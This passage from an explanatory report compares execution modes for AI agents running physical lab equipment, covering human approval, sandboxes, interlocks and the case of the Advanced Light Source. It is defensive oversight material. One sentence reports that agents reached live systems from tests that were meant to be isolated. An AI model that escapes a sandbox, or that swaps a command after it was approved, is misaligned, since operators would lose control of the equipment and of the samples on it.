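# Human-in-the-Loop Versus Full Autonomy for AI Agents That Control Physical Equipment

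## What are the execution modes, and what do they control?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Most agents work on code, documents and web pages, but some now operate physical equipment. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote the recipes for a vacuum machine that deposits ruthenium and carbon in layers a few nanometres thick. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that control X-ray instruments at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois. In *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents ran fifteen rounds of a wastewater experiment without human intervention.

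Whoever connects an agent to a machine has to choose an execution mode, the rule for what happens when the agent proposes a command. In analysis-only mode, the agent can read data and give advice but cannot send commands that change the equipment. In sandbox mode, its commands run on a simulated or otherwise isolated copy of the equipment. In human-in-the-loop mode, a command reaches the equipment only after a person approves it. In full execution mode, commands go through without that approval. Most of the disagreement is about the last two modes, because requiring approval takes a person's time at every step, while dropping it removes the last human check before something moves or heats up.

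### From a request to a warm sample

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to heat a sample to 80 °C. The model can only produce text and has no direct connection to the heater, so the software around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model responds with a structured request, in effect "call the tool set_temperature with the value 80". Many laboratories now pass such requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for offering tools to models.

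The request goes first to a tool server, a separate program that can check it. Checks matter because language models reliably produce calls that are correct in form but physically unreasonable, such as a microscope stage tilt of 95° or a negative exposure time, according to *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026). The paper's server for electron microscopes, which was tested against a simulator, accepts tilts between −80° and +80° and exposures between a thousandth of a second and a minute. It refuses anything else before the instrument's own software receives it. A heater's server could refuse 800 °C in the same way, but it would still accept 80 °C for a sample that melts at 60 °C, because 80 °C is normal for the heater and the limits don't account for the sample.

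The driver or control system then translates the call into a form the device can process. In Chen and colleagues' laboratory, the checked request becomes a message in MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. Large research facilities often use EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, in which each value that software can read or set has its own named channel. For the sample on the heater, only one number changes at this point, the setpoint, which goes from 25 to 80.

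The setpoint is the value that a controller is told to reach and hold. The controller sits in or near the heater, repeatedly compares the measured temperature with the setpoint, and adjusts the power without the agent's involvement. In the system Penkov and colleagues describe, the agent is even further removed from the hardware. Their workstation runs Windows, which cannot keep time accurately enough for the shutter that sets the thickness of each layer, so separate motor controllers do the timing, and the agent writes its recipe two levels above them. An agent's command to equipment usually tells another machine to pursue some value, and that machine then produces the physical change, such as a motor turning or, here, a metal plate warming up.

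Finally, the agent has to get a reading back, which normally takes a second request. The beamline assistant in *VISION* (2024) has one command that sets the temperature of a sample stage and another that reads it. The model's instructions include a warning that the first command is not "blocking", meaning that it returns immediately, before the sample reaches the set temperature. When the agent receives a report of success, the sample may still be at 25 °C.

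On the deposition machine, success means only that the control software has accepted the request, because every tool that changes something returns at that point. If an interlock (a mechanism independent of the agent that blocks an action when a condition is not met) then blocks the action, only the event log shows it. Penkov and colleagues also found that the software accepted one form of power supply command but discarded it without logging it, so the supply appeared to the agent to be on when it was off. They prescribe reading the device's actual state after every command.

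### Read and write access

Execution modes mostly control an agent's write access, which is permission to change values on equipment, such as a temperature setpoint. Read access is permission to obtain values, such as a sample's current temperature. The laboratory software in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), for example, gives its agent more than 40 tools. Tools that only read run automatically, while tools that change something run only after a user explicitly approves them.

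Reading and control are harder to separate in practice than they look in a list of tools. Du and colleagues point out that taking one image at a beamline requires moving motors, controlling shutters and collecting data from the detector. An agent with read access alone can view the last image and read that the sample is at 25 °C, but it cannot take a new image or find out how the sample behaves at 80 °C.

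The agent's instructions are the weakest place to set a limit on what the agent can change, because the model may misinterpret or misapply a sentence such as "do not change the temperature". Du and colleagues recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway exposes selected channels as read-only by default and allows writing only to those that a particular job requires. Changes to the agent's code cannot lift this restriction.

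Agents can also have different levels of write access. The deposition machine has three cumulative tiers, Read, Recipe and Manual, and an agent's access key grants one of them. An agent with only the Read tier can inspect the machine but cannot upload or start a recipe. The control software checks the tier again on every incoming command. No tier allows control of the whole machine. The workstation can read the state of the vacuum system but cannot command it, regardless of who is using the workstation.

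### Why heating a sample is different from editing a file

Software agents work under similar rules. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a read-only tier for browsing code, a sandbox tier for edits in an isolated workspace, and a full-access tier that requires human approval for actions such as deployment and destructive file operations. Some software actions are irreversible, but much of a coding agent's work can be rerun from the same starting point, with the same patch and settings, under comparable conditions, which is rarely possible with physical equipment.

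The clearest difference between physical and digital agents is that many physical changes cannot be reversed. A protein that has unfolded at 80 °C will not necessarily refold when it cools, and there may be no second sample. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling what robots may do while they run, distinguishes physical agents from purely digital ones because physical execution takes place over time and can enter irreversible states.

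Equipment also keeps its state between runs. If Monday's experiment left the heater at 80 °C, Tuesday's agent starts with a hot plate, whatever its notes contain. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) list this persistence among the reasons the laboratory is a harder setting than software engineering, along with drift, noise and the damage a wrong command can do. On the deposition machine, alarms also stay on the active list until an operator resets it, so an entry shows only that an alarm went off at some point since the last reset.

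Then there is time. The heater keeps heating while the model generates its next step, and the effect of a change arrives late. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) contains a worked case in which an agent must calculate the temperatures of two small heaters 30 seconds ahead. Each weighs 4 grams, with a heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram per degree, a surface of 0.0012 square metres and a heat-transfer coefficient of 10 watts per square metre per degree. Leaving radiation aside, the time constant of such a heater is

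τ = (0.004 × 500) / (10 × 0.0012) ≈ 167 seconds.

After a change in power, the heater covers about 63% of the distance to its new steady temperature in one time constant, but only about a sixth in the first 30 seconds. An agent that checks the temperature after 30 seconds, finds the heater too cool and adds more power will overshoot. A good controller takes over this calculation, but the agent still has to wait and risks acting on an outdated reading.

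Delay also makes lost connections harder to handle. If the link drops after the agent sends "set 80 °C", the agent can't tell whether the heater received the command. Resending it is harmless because the setpoint is 80 °C either way, but resending "raise by 10 degrees" could raise the temperature by 20. Both kinds of command are common (*VISION* accepts "move sample x to 1.5" and "move sample x by 1.5"). After a reconnection, the software on the deposition machine therefore repeats only read requests and leaves the agent to find out whether its other commands were carried out.

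An abort on that machine starts a shutdown that takes about 30 seconds, and the abort call returns long before the machine is safe.

### The same command in each mode

In analysis-only mode, the agent reads the temperature, may study earlier data, and recommends 80 °C. A person then decides whether to set the heater, because the agent has no tool that can change the setpoint.

In a sandbox, commands follow most of the same path but end at a simulator instead of real equipment. Dos Reis and Dravid's simulator sits behind the same interface as a real microscope would, so the same checks reject the same arguments whichever is connected. When the agent calls set_temperature, the server passes the call on and a simulated heater climbs to 80 °C, but no physical equipment heats up.

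Under human-in-the-loop control, a request stops for human review before it reaches the driver. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running agents on control systems, pauses before any side effect and shows the operator the proposed plan or code. The operator can approve it, reject it or edit it, for example by changing a value from 80 to 70. The software saves its state so that work can resume later.

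Under full execution, the command runs without approval, but server checks and interlocks still apply. On the deposition machine, an interlock that stops an action from the operator's panel also stops the equivalent call from the agent.

Campaign approval falls between these last two modes. A person approves a goal and a set of limits once, and the agent then acts within them without further approval. For the heater, the limits might be a temperature between 20 and 90 °C, a maximum change of 5 °C per minute, and a six o'clock end time. The agent could then set the heater to 80 °C without review, but not to 95 °C. Du and colleagues describe something like this when they write that an agent may adapt "within approved bounds" during an experiment.

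| Mode | What happens to "set 80 °C" | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis-only | The agent recommends it; a person sets the heater | The person at the controls, by not following the advice |
| Sandbox | A simulated heater goes to 80 °C | Nobody needs to, since nothing real heats up |
| Human-in-the-loop | The command waits for approval | The approver, before heating starts |
| Campaign approval | It goes through if 80 °C is within the limits | The approver, when setting the limits; an operator, once heating has started |
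| Full execution | It goes through | An operator who happens to be watching, once heating has started |

How long a permission lasts is a design choice. Penkov and colleagues contrast their own machine, where a standing key grants a whole class of commands, with an agent platform for trapped-ion experiments that requires a separate authorization token for each operation. The platform issues most tokens automatically once the operation passes a simulation, but a human operator issues the tokens for sensitive operations. A standing key is closer to campaign approval, though it isn't tied to a goal. On the deposition machine, rules such as "ask a person before changing to a new pair of materials" exist only in a written prescription that the operator applies.

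Campaign approval also means that the person judges a range of settings in advance instead of one setting for a particular sample. Someone who approves a range from 20 to 90 °C in the morning has approved 80 °C without knowing whether or when it will come up, while someone approving 80 °C right before it is used can look at the sample first.

### Approving and watching

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the user's role and distinguishes approvers from observers. The agent must turn to an approver for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set beforehand. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. People often blur this distinction by calling an agent supervised when a person is merely present.

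The heater stays at 25 °C until an approver acts, but it heats the sample to 80 °C unless an observer intervenes. Observation is still useful because an observer who sees the temperature pass 60 °C can cut the power. Du and colleagues want immediate operator override for every agent that can move or change equipment, including those that need approval for some actions. But an observer intervenes only after the action has begun, which may be too late when shutdown is slow and the sample is fragile. A run that a person watches without having to approve anything therefore counts as full execution.

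### The modes in one system: InstrMCP

Cai and colleagues built InstrMCP to connect coding agents to instruments in small physics laboratories. The agent and the experimentalist share a notebook, a document made of runnable code cells, and the experimentalist selects one of three privilege levels.

At the safe level, or analysis-only mode, the agent can only read instrument states, the measurement database and the notebook. The unsafe level adds tools that insert, edit, delete and run notebook cells, and the agent changes instrument settings by running code in those cells. This is the level with a human in the loop, because the experimentalist must approve each use of these tools in a consent dialog before it takes effect. The dangerous level approves every request automatically. Its designers intend it for simulations, or for fully autonomous work where the behaviour of the apparatus is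 well known.

The fourth case is simulation. In its virtual-laboratory setting, InstrMCP replaces the hardware with virtual instruments that return values interpolated from real recorded measurements. Cai and colleagues run Q-devBench, their benchmark of laboratory agents, in this setting at the dangerous privilege level, so that no one has to click through the dialogs during trials. The same privilege level can therefore mean a sandbox or full execution, depending on whether the connected instruments are virtual or real. To know which mode an agent is in, an operator has to check both the privilege level and whether the instruments are virtual.

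The consent dialog applies to a whole cell of code, which can contain many instrument commands. In a sample session printed by Cai and colleagues, a few lines sweep a magnet from −9 to +9 tesla in 200 steps. At the unsafe level, one approval to run that cell would allow all 200 steps. Similarly, approving a loop that heats a sample from 25 to 80 °C in steps and measures at each one is already partway to approving a campaign. A separate scanner checks the code for suspicious programming patterns, such as attempts to start other processes, but not for excessive temperatures. Cai and colleagues put temperature ramps of a cryostat, the vessel that keeps samples extremely cold, out of scope because they say these would require safety interlocks beyond the consent framework.

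### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers classified machines by their degree of independence long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and proposed a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. At the fifth level, the computer carries out an action if the person approves it. At the sixth, the person watches, and the computer goes ahead unless they stop it in time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the current scales for AI agents back to this one, through the levels of driving automation.

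A single scale cannot easily describe a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An agent that collects every temperature reading, works out where the sample changes phase and chooses a setting of 80 °C is highly automated in the first three stages. If a technician then turns the dial, the fourth stage is not automated, and this combination is analysis-only mode.

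The stages help readers interpret newer labels, which often describe a whole workflow. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research agents, includes a level called "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", at which the AI runs tools and analyses while people judge whether the results are valid. A person can verify a result after the experiment is over, so an agent at this level could have heated the sample to 80 °C without asking anyone, even though the label sounds like it describes a human in the loop.

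## What do analysis-only and sandbox modes offer, and where do they stop?

Analysis-only and sandbox modes are sensible starting points because a bad command can't directly break working equipment. Operators also use the results to decide whether to give an agent more access. That decision takes more care, because an agent can do well in a sandbox and badly on the real machine.

### Advice without write access

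*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant to help operators diagnose faults in the Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT), a detector in the ALICE experiment at CERN. ALICE is a large experiment that records collisions of heavy nuclei. It cannot take physics data without FIT, which supplies the timing and the main trigger signal, so operators watch the detector around the clock. When some of its channels start to return poor data, the operator has to compare several programs under time pressure to work out whether the cause is a communication glitch, a wrong setting in the electronics or a broken part.

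In the planned pilot, the assistant can query sensor readings, alarm histories and documentation, but it cannot execute any control action. The language model runs on a network with no internet connection. Each document passage it retrieves comes with an identifier, version and date, so the operator can check that a procedure is still in force. A later stage would move the assistant from analysis-only to human-in-the-loop mode by adding "Quick Commands", buttons for pre-approved procedures such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. The assistant would propose a command with a reason and a preview of the low-level operations, and the operator would have to confirm it.

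The assistant is still a proposal, so there are no results yet. Mermer and colleagues plan to compare how long operators take to diagnose a fault with and without the assistant, and to have them mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The accuracy figure will therefore depend on the operators' judgement, and someone who follows a plausible but wrong suggestion may also mark it correct.

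AutoPILOT is closer to the equipment. Du and colleagues describe it as still under development for several beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source. It is a chat panel inside B-PILOT, a graphical program for building, queuing and monitoring measurements. The agent can look up the available devices and measurement plans, answer questions about them and draft a command, which the user reviews before queuing or running it. The agent's own tools are read-only, so its permissions make this analysis-only mode. But the draft is already in the program that can run it, and a user who accepts it does much the same thing as an approver in human-in-the-loop mode.

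Without that kind of integration, someone has to copy the values across. *Opportunities for Retrieval and Tool Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Facilities* (2023) describes how a user at the same facility lines up an X-ray instrument with a crystal. The user must copy the crystal's lattice information and the chosen diffraction peak into the control program, which then moves the motors. The developers removed this copying step by giving the model a tool to fetch the lattice constants from a database and another with write access to set the instrument. They then ran the whole sequence on a beamline from a single request.

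Copying by hand adds errors that weren't in the agent's advice. A person can type 8 instead of 80, or enter a number as a distance when the agent meant a position. Copying also adds delay, which makes the advice less current. The small heater from the previous section has a time constant of 167 seconds, so if a person reaches the controls two minutes after the agent took its reading, the heater's temperature has already moved about halfway to its steady value.

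Analysis-only mode reliably prevents an agent from acting on its own mistakes. An invented command or a misread instruction cannot move a motor unless a person enters it. But the agent can still give wrong advice, and a person can carry it out. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a language model forecast a heater's temperature. Between the first check at 3 seconds and the last at 30 seconds, the correct temperature rose by about 0.5 degrees, while the model's forecast rose by 3.7. In one printed example, the model ignored heat losses. An operator who trusted such a forecast would turn the power down far too early.

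These were older models, but Du and colleagues still recommend that agents leave numerical work to validated analysis software. They also want the agent to show its assumptions, fitted values, uncertainties and plots, because an expert can check those more easily than a bare recommendation.

### What the different sandboxes leave out

"Sandbox" covers several set-ups, and the main types differ in what replaces the equipment. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that a result from any of them supports a claim about the real system only under stated assumptions, including which physical effects the sandbox represents.

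| Type | What replaces the equipment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Software that models the equipment | Any physics its developers did not model |
| Digital twin | A model that live data keeps in step with one particular machine | Unmodelled physics, and changes that no sensor reports |
| Replayed instruments | Recorded measurements, with interpolation between them | Drift, effects of earlier settings, and conditions nobody recorded |
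| Hardware-in-the-loop test | A simulated process, connected to real controllers or devices | The real process, such as the sample and its surroundings |

van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *EnvTrace*, built a simulator of a beamline at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York State. It offers the same named channels as the real hardware and keeps track of the state, so a second motor move starts where the first one ended. It does not produce detector images or model the precise thermodynamics of a temperature ramp. If an agent sets a sample stage to 80 °C, the simulator can confirm that the right channel received the value 80 at the right point in the sequence. It cannot show whether the real stage would overshoot or whether the protein on it would unfold.

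Checking the sequence still catches serious mistakes. One task asked for a grid of measurements covering 0.3 by 0.6 millimetres. The model Athene-v2 wrote the right loops but used the command that moves the sample *by* a distance instead of the one that moves it *to* a position. The moves add up, so the sample would have ended 1.8 millimetres across and 3.6 along, six times too far in both directions. The simulator recorded the wrong positions without any risk to a real stage.

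Van der Vleuten and colleagues used the same simulator to compare 31 models on 116 simple commands and 20 tasks with loops or conditions. The score mostly measures whether the code produces the same changes in the same order as a reference solution. The best models scored above 95% on the simple commands and around 90% on the harder tasks, where two beamline scientists scored 94% and 85%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so language models could usually code a well-described control sequence by then.

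A digital twin also takes in data from a particular machine. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a pipetting robot at Google. The twin tracks containers, liquid volumes and pipette tips. Before the robot does anything, the software copies the current state and runs the agent's commands on the copy. In one case, the agent tried to lower eight tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move, and the agent switched to mixing with seven.

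The seven-tip plan was physically possible, but it spoiled the measurement. Mixing coated the insides of those seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed out and added 4.9 microlitres to each 12-microlitre transfer. The eighth tip stayed dry and delivered the correct amount, so it appeared to deliver about 28% too little compared with the others. The twin tracks volumes but does not model a film of liquid inside a plastic tip. The agent found the cause only by running further experiments on the real robot. When it left a different tip dry, the apparent fault moved to that tip.

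The twin also missed layering. Each step in a series of twofold dilutions should pass on half of the dye, but dense dye collected at the bottom of the wells, and nearly 70% went forward each time. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a human operator worked out the details from video. After the agent raised the tips 1.5 millimetres off the bottom and changed how it mixed, the average dilution per step was between 1.92 and 1.99, close to the intended 2.

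Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which are unrelated to human-in-the-loop control, simulate the physical process but use some of the real devices. For the heater, an engineer could connect the actual temperature controller to a computer that simulates the heating element and the sample. The test would show how quickly the controller responds and what it does when a signal drops out, but not what 80 °C does to the sample. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) lists such tests as necessary future work to find out how its controller performs with sensor noise and imperfect actuators.

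In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to a bench of real radio devices with a spectrum analyser and other measuring instruments, under safety limits enforced in code. Access to the bench raised the share of completed tasks from 54% to 79%, and from 17% to 83% on the hardest task. It also halved the time per task. An agent that writes radio software cannot tell from the code alone whether a signal arrives, so keeping it away from hardware makes it less useful as well as safer.

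### Q-devBench: good at measuring, worse at analysis

The most detailed sandbox test of laboratory agents is Q-devBench, which Cai and colleagues built from 37 real tasks in condensed-matter physics: 18 on electrical transport, 17 on scanning-probe imaging, and two on calibration and model choice. Its virtual instruments replay recorded data and interpolate between the recorded points. At those points, 35 of the 37 instruments match the original data to within 1%. Most match exactly because the interpolation passes through the recorded points by construction, so the check provides little evidence of their accuracy between points.

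In one task, the agent has to scan a chromium oxide surface, count its flat terraces and find the height of the steps between them. The expected answer is nine terraces, with steps of about 0.454 nanometres. Measurement covers finding the microscope, setting up the scan, collecting the image and plotting it, while analysis covers extracting the right numbers and interpreting them.

Ten agent configurations, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with different effort settings, attempted every task five times, totaling 1,850 runs. InstrMCP approved every request automatically. The configurations met 70–83% of the measurement criteria but only 28–46% of the analysis criteria, and the average grade was 1.89 out of 4. Errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36% of the missing elements, and mistakes in operating the instruments for about 1.5%.

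This result weakens the case for analysis-only mode, which leaves the agent with the part of the work it does worse. A similar pattern appeared in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026), in which an agent used a real X-ray microscope to position a plastic sample, image it and count its internal defects. Moving the instrument was more reliable because tested, calibrated tools did the calculations. Picking out the defects was the least reliable step because it depended on code the agent wrote during the job.

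Agents do poorly on Q-devBench partly because they have to measure and analyse in the same session. Cai and colleagues gave nine of the ten configurations clean reference data as files, with no instruments to operate, and asked only for the analysis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the share of analysis criteria met rose by an average of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.28). Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.46 to 0.79, and GPT-5.3-codex from 0.44 to 0.81. The agents no longer had to plan measurements, carry a long history of tool calls, or depend on data they had collected themselves. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

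The clean-data condition differs from analysis-only mode because it changed the data the agent received, not its permissions. An agent with read access to a real instrument has to work with whatever the last run produced, including gaps and drift, so removing write access would not by itself improve its analysis by 0.26.

The measurement scores probably overstate the agents' ability, too. Cai and colleagues note that the virtual instruments omit noise floors, drift, interference between channels and hysteresis, in which a reading depends on how the equipment reached its present setting. On live hardware, an experimenter must also decide how long to wait at each point and how many readings to average. Virtual measurements take no time, so an agent gains nothing by choosing a quick, informative sweep over a slow one.

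Grades also depend on the choice of tasks. The average grade of nine configurations rose from 1.88 to 3.07 on 47 further tasks that an automated pipeline generated from published papers, probably because those tasks were narrower. A language model did all the grading. A second model gave the same grade in 163 of 207 rechecked runs, although both relied on the same initial review of the agent's code.

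Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the percentages are likely to be out of date.

### From simulation to hardware

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* tested the same GPT-3.5 controller on real heaters and on a simulated copy. The simulation paused the heaters while the model worked out its next step. The real heaters kept heating, so the temperature no longer matched the value the model had used, and the software sent more proposals back for correction. The average response time was 34 seconds on the real heaters and 12 in the simulation. The average temperature error was 1.03 on the real heaters and 0.62 in the simulation.

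A sandbox can also rank two systems correctly but misjudge the gap between them. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a PID controller, the standard kind that adjusts power according to the size, duration and rate of change of the error, had an average error of 0.21 in simulation and 0.76 on the real heaters. The language model's error was three times the PID controller's in simulation, but only about a third higher on hardware.

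The drop can be much larger. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), a specialised controller, not a language model, steered instruments through blood vessels. It succeeded in 81% of simulated runs but only 23% of runs in a physical model of the vessels. One likely reason is that small errors in control and tracking build up over a long route. A simulator that makes each step slightly too easy can therefore greatly overestimate the success rate for the whole task. For example, if a route had 20 independent steps that all had to succeed, a 99% success rate per step would give roughly 81% overall, while 93% per step would give roughly 23%.

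Language-model agents face the same problem. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) compared matched tasks in simulation and on real robots. Both specialised robot models and the coding agent Codex generally did worse on the real robots, with exceptions such as Codex's higher score on recovery tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, found that most results for agents that write robot code come from simulation alone, with no matched real trials to show how well those results predict performance on hardware.

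Better simulators can make predictions more accurate. In one two-armed robot set-up described in the survey, a careful reconstruction had an average error in predicted scores of 7.0 points, compared with 17.5 for a standard open-source method. The survey also reports that the Gemini Robotics team found unsafe behaviour in simulation and then reproduced it on the real robot. Dangerous actions in a sandbox are therefore worth taking seriously, although their absence is only weak evidence of safety.

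Developers can also measure the gap and correct for it. The method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a small number of runs carried out both in simulation and on hardware. In its simplest form, the idea is

estimated real success = average simulated success + average difference (real − simulated) in the paired runs.

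Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 20 paired runs, it succeeds 19 times in simulation and 14 times on hardware, a difference of 25 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from the 95% gives a corrected estimate of 70%, with a wide margin of error because it rests on only 20 real runs. The simulated runs narrow that margin only if they tend to succeed and fail in the same cases as the real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that when the correlation between simulated and real results was low, extra simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than one based on the real runs alone.

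Even a physically accurate sandbox tests agents only on the tasks someone put into it. Johnson and Abshire recorded 1,949 runs of 105 agent configurations on 53 microscopy tests and trained statistical models to predict which runs would pass. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the better model scored 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but only 0.55 for tests absent from its training data. The records were useful for identifying hard tests, but not for deciding which agent to trust with a new kind of task.

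### How much do failure-free runs prove?

Suppose an agent completes every run in a sandbox without a harmful command. How low does that put its failure rate? Let *p* be the chance of failure in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

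Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 failure-free runs, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.2% takes about 1,500 failure-free runs. After only ten successful demonstrations, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at the same confidence level.

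Even a 0.2% failure rate may be too high. A machine that does 50 runs a week does 2,600 a year, and about five of those would fail. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does, such as blurring an image or ruining a detector.

Sandboxes are appealing largely because so many runs are needed. If an experiment takes an hour, 1,500 runs on one real machine take more than 62 days running continuously, while simulated copies can run side by side. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 475 runs in total, with no further failures.

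The test runs have to be independent. An operator who repeats 30 heating scenarios ten times each has 300 runs but may have little more than 30 independent tests, since an agent that handles a scenario correctly once will often do so again. In the worst case, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 1%. The runs also need to resemble the jobs the agent will get later, and if the model or its instructions change, the old results describe a different agent.

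The bound describes the failure rate only in the sandbox. It carries over to the real machine only if the sandbox produces the same failures at about the same rate and can detect them. The pipetting twin does not represent the film inside the tips, so it could run the seven-tip plan 1,500 times without a fault while the real robot still carried dye from one step to the next. More simulated runs reduce uncertainty only about failures the simulator models. For other failures, the operator needs real trials, and the 3/*n* rule then applies to the much smaller number of real runs.

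### Isolation from live equipment

In 2026, agents reached real systems from tests that their developers had meant to isolate, so a sandbox must have no route to live equipment. Singh and colleagues list poorly isolated connections to production systems as a recurring weakness of security-testing sandboxes.

Realistic simulators make this mistake easier. The beamline simulator in *EnvTrace* runs the same code as the real beamline, with the same channel names and network protocol. This makes its tests useful, but it also means that a command such as "move sample x to 5.8" looks the same whether or not a real motor will respond. Network and access controls must separate the simulator from the real equipment, because telling the agent that it is in a simulation doesn't stop its commands from reaching a real motor.

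A digital twin needs a connection to the machine to stay up to date, but during a test that connection can be one-way, with readings going to the twin and no commands going to the machine. In Delley and colleagues' system, agents use one tool to try commands on a virtual copy and a separate tool to send them to the robot. To keep an agent in sandbox mode, an operator would have to withhold the sending tool and close any other path to the robot's controls.

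Hardware-in-the-loop tests need more than network isolation because some of the equipment is real and may move or heat up. Singh and colleagues call for physical containment at this stage, including interlocks and emergency stops.

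## How does human approval of an agent's commands work?

Human-in-the-loop mode protects equipment only if the person approving a command can tell what it will do, the command that runs is the one they saw, and the machine is in the state they thought it was in.

### From proposal to log entry

The *Architecture Overview* for Osprey, a framework that several accelerators use to run agents, gives a complete example. An operator asks the agent to raise the current in a corrector, a magnet that steers the beam, by 0.5 A. The agent finds the magnet's control channel, reads the present current of 1.2 A and proposes to write 1.7 A. Osprey checks a kill switch that can block every write, then compares the new value with the channel's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step. Osprey asks the operator to approve the write to the channel SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT only after these checks. If the operator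 approves, the software writes the value, reads it back and reports the result.

The prompt shows the actual change, which is safer than showing the agent's summary of it. But it leaves out the existing current, so the operator can't tell from the prompt alone how big the step is. Showing "1.2 → 1.7 A" would make the change easier to judge. In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose that every request for a hazardous or irreversible action include readable parameter values, side effects and a hazard class. LAP, the Lab Agent Protocol, is a proposed standard for communication between agents and instruments that so far exists only as a specification.

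The operator can approve the command, reject it or edit it. The software has to check an edited command again. In the worked example, the limit check comes before approval, so the operator never has to review a command that the software would refuse. In *Status of Osprey*, Hellert, Martino and colleagues place the check after approval, where it also catches bad edits. The check takes almost no time, so a system can run it both before and after approval.

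The software also has to stop the agent from getting approval for one command and then running another. In LAP, an approval contains a fingerprint calculated from the exact parameters, the instrument and the type of operation. If the agent changes an approved 1.7 A to 1.8 A, the fingerprint no longer matches and the instrument rejects the command. Each approval works only once and has an expiry time.

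Just before execution, the software should read the machine's state again. If a colleague has meanwhile raised the corrector's current to 1.6 A, setting it to 1.7 A no longer produces the half-ampere change the operator asked for. Afterwards, the system writes a log entry. Du and colleagues want the entry to record who made the call, the tool and its arguments, the result, who had control of the instrument and whether an operator intervened.

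If nobody answers an approval request, the command should not run, and the request should expire so that someone doesn't approve it the next morning without noticing how old it is. The equipment also needs a safe state to wait in, which isn't always its current state. For example, a sample that can withstand 80 °C for ten minutes may not survive an hour, so whoever sets up the run should decide in advance whether the heater holds its temperature or cools down when no answer comes. Stopping should never require approval, and LAP lets an emergency stop bypass both approvals and reservations.

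Human approval works only if commands go through the approval step. Du and colleagues describe a tool server for X-ray instruments that has no approval step because its developers expect the agent's own software to provide one. If someone connects an agent whose software lacks this step, commands go straight to the hardware.

### The experiment at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, is a ring in which circulating electrons give off X-rays for more than 40 beamlines. Its control system has more than 230,000 process variables, or named channels. Losing the beam interrupts dozens of experiments, usually for at least 30 minutes. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Accelerator Assistant, an agent built on Osprey, ran an experiment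 there.

The experiment concerned insertion devices, rows of magnets that make the electrons emit X-rays. Operators tune them by changing the gap between the magnets, which can also disturb the beam. A user asked the assistant in ordinary English to find the range of gaps from the last three days, sweep every device through its range and back, and plot the effect on the beam's vertical size. The assistant drew up a plan and then worked through it:

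1. A small language model converted "last three days" into exact dates.
2. A search agent matched "ID gap" and "beam size" to the right channels, using a database of about 10,000 key variables.
3. The assistant retrieved the recorded gaps from the archive.
4. A first script calculated the smallest and largest gap for each device.
5. A second script moved each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, with 30 points in the range. At each point it waited 5 seconds and then measured the beam size five times at 5 readings per second.
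6. A third script plotted the results, which showed that the beam size did not depend noticeably on whether the gap was opening or closing.

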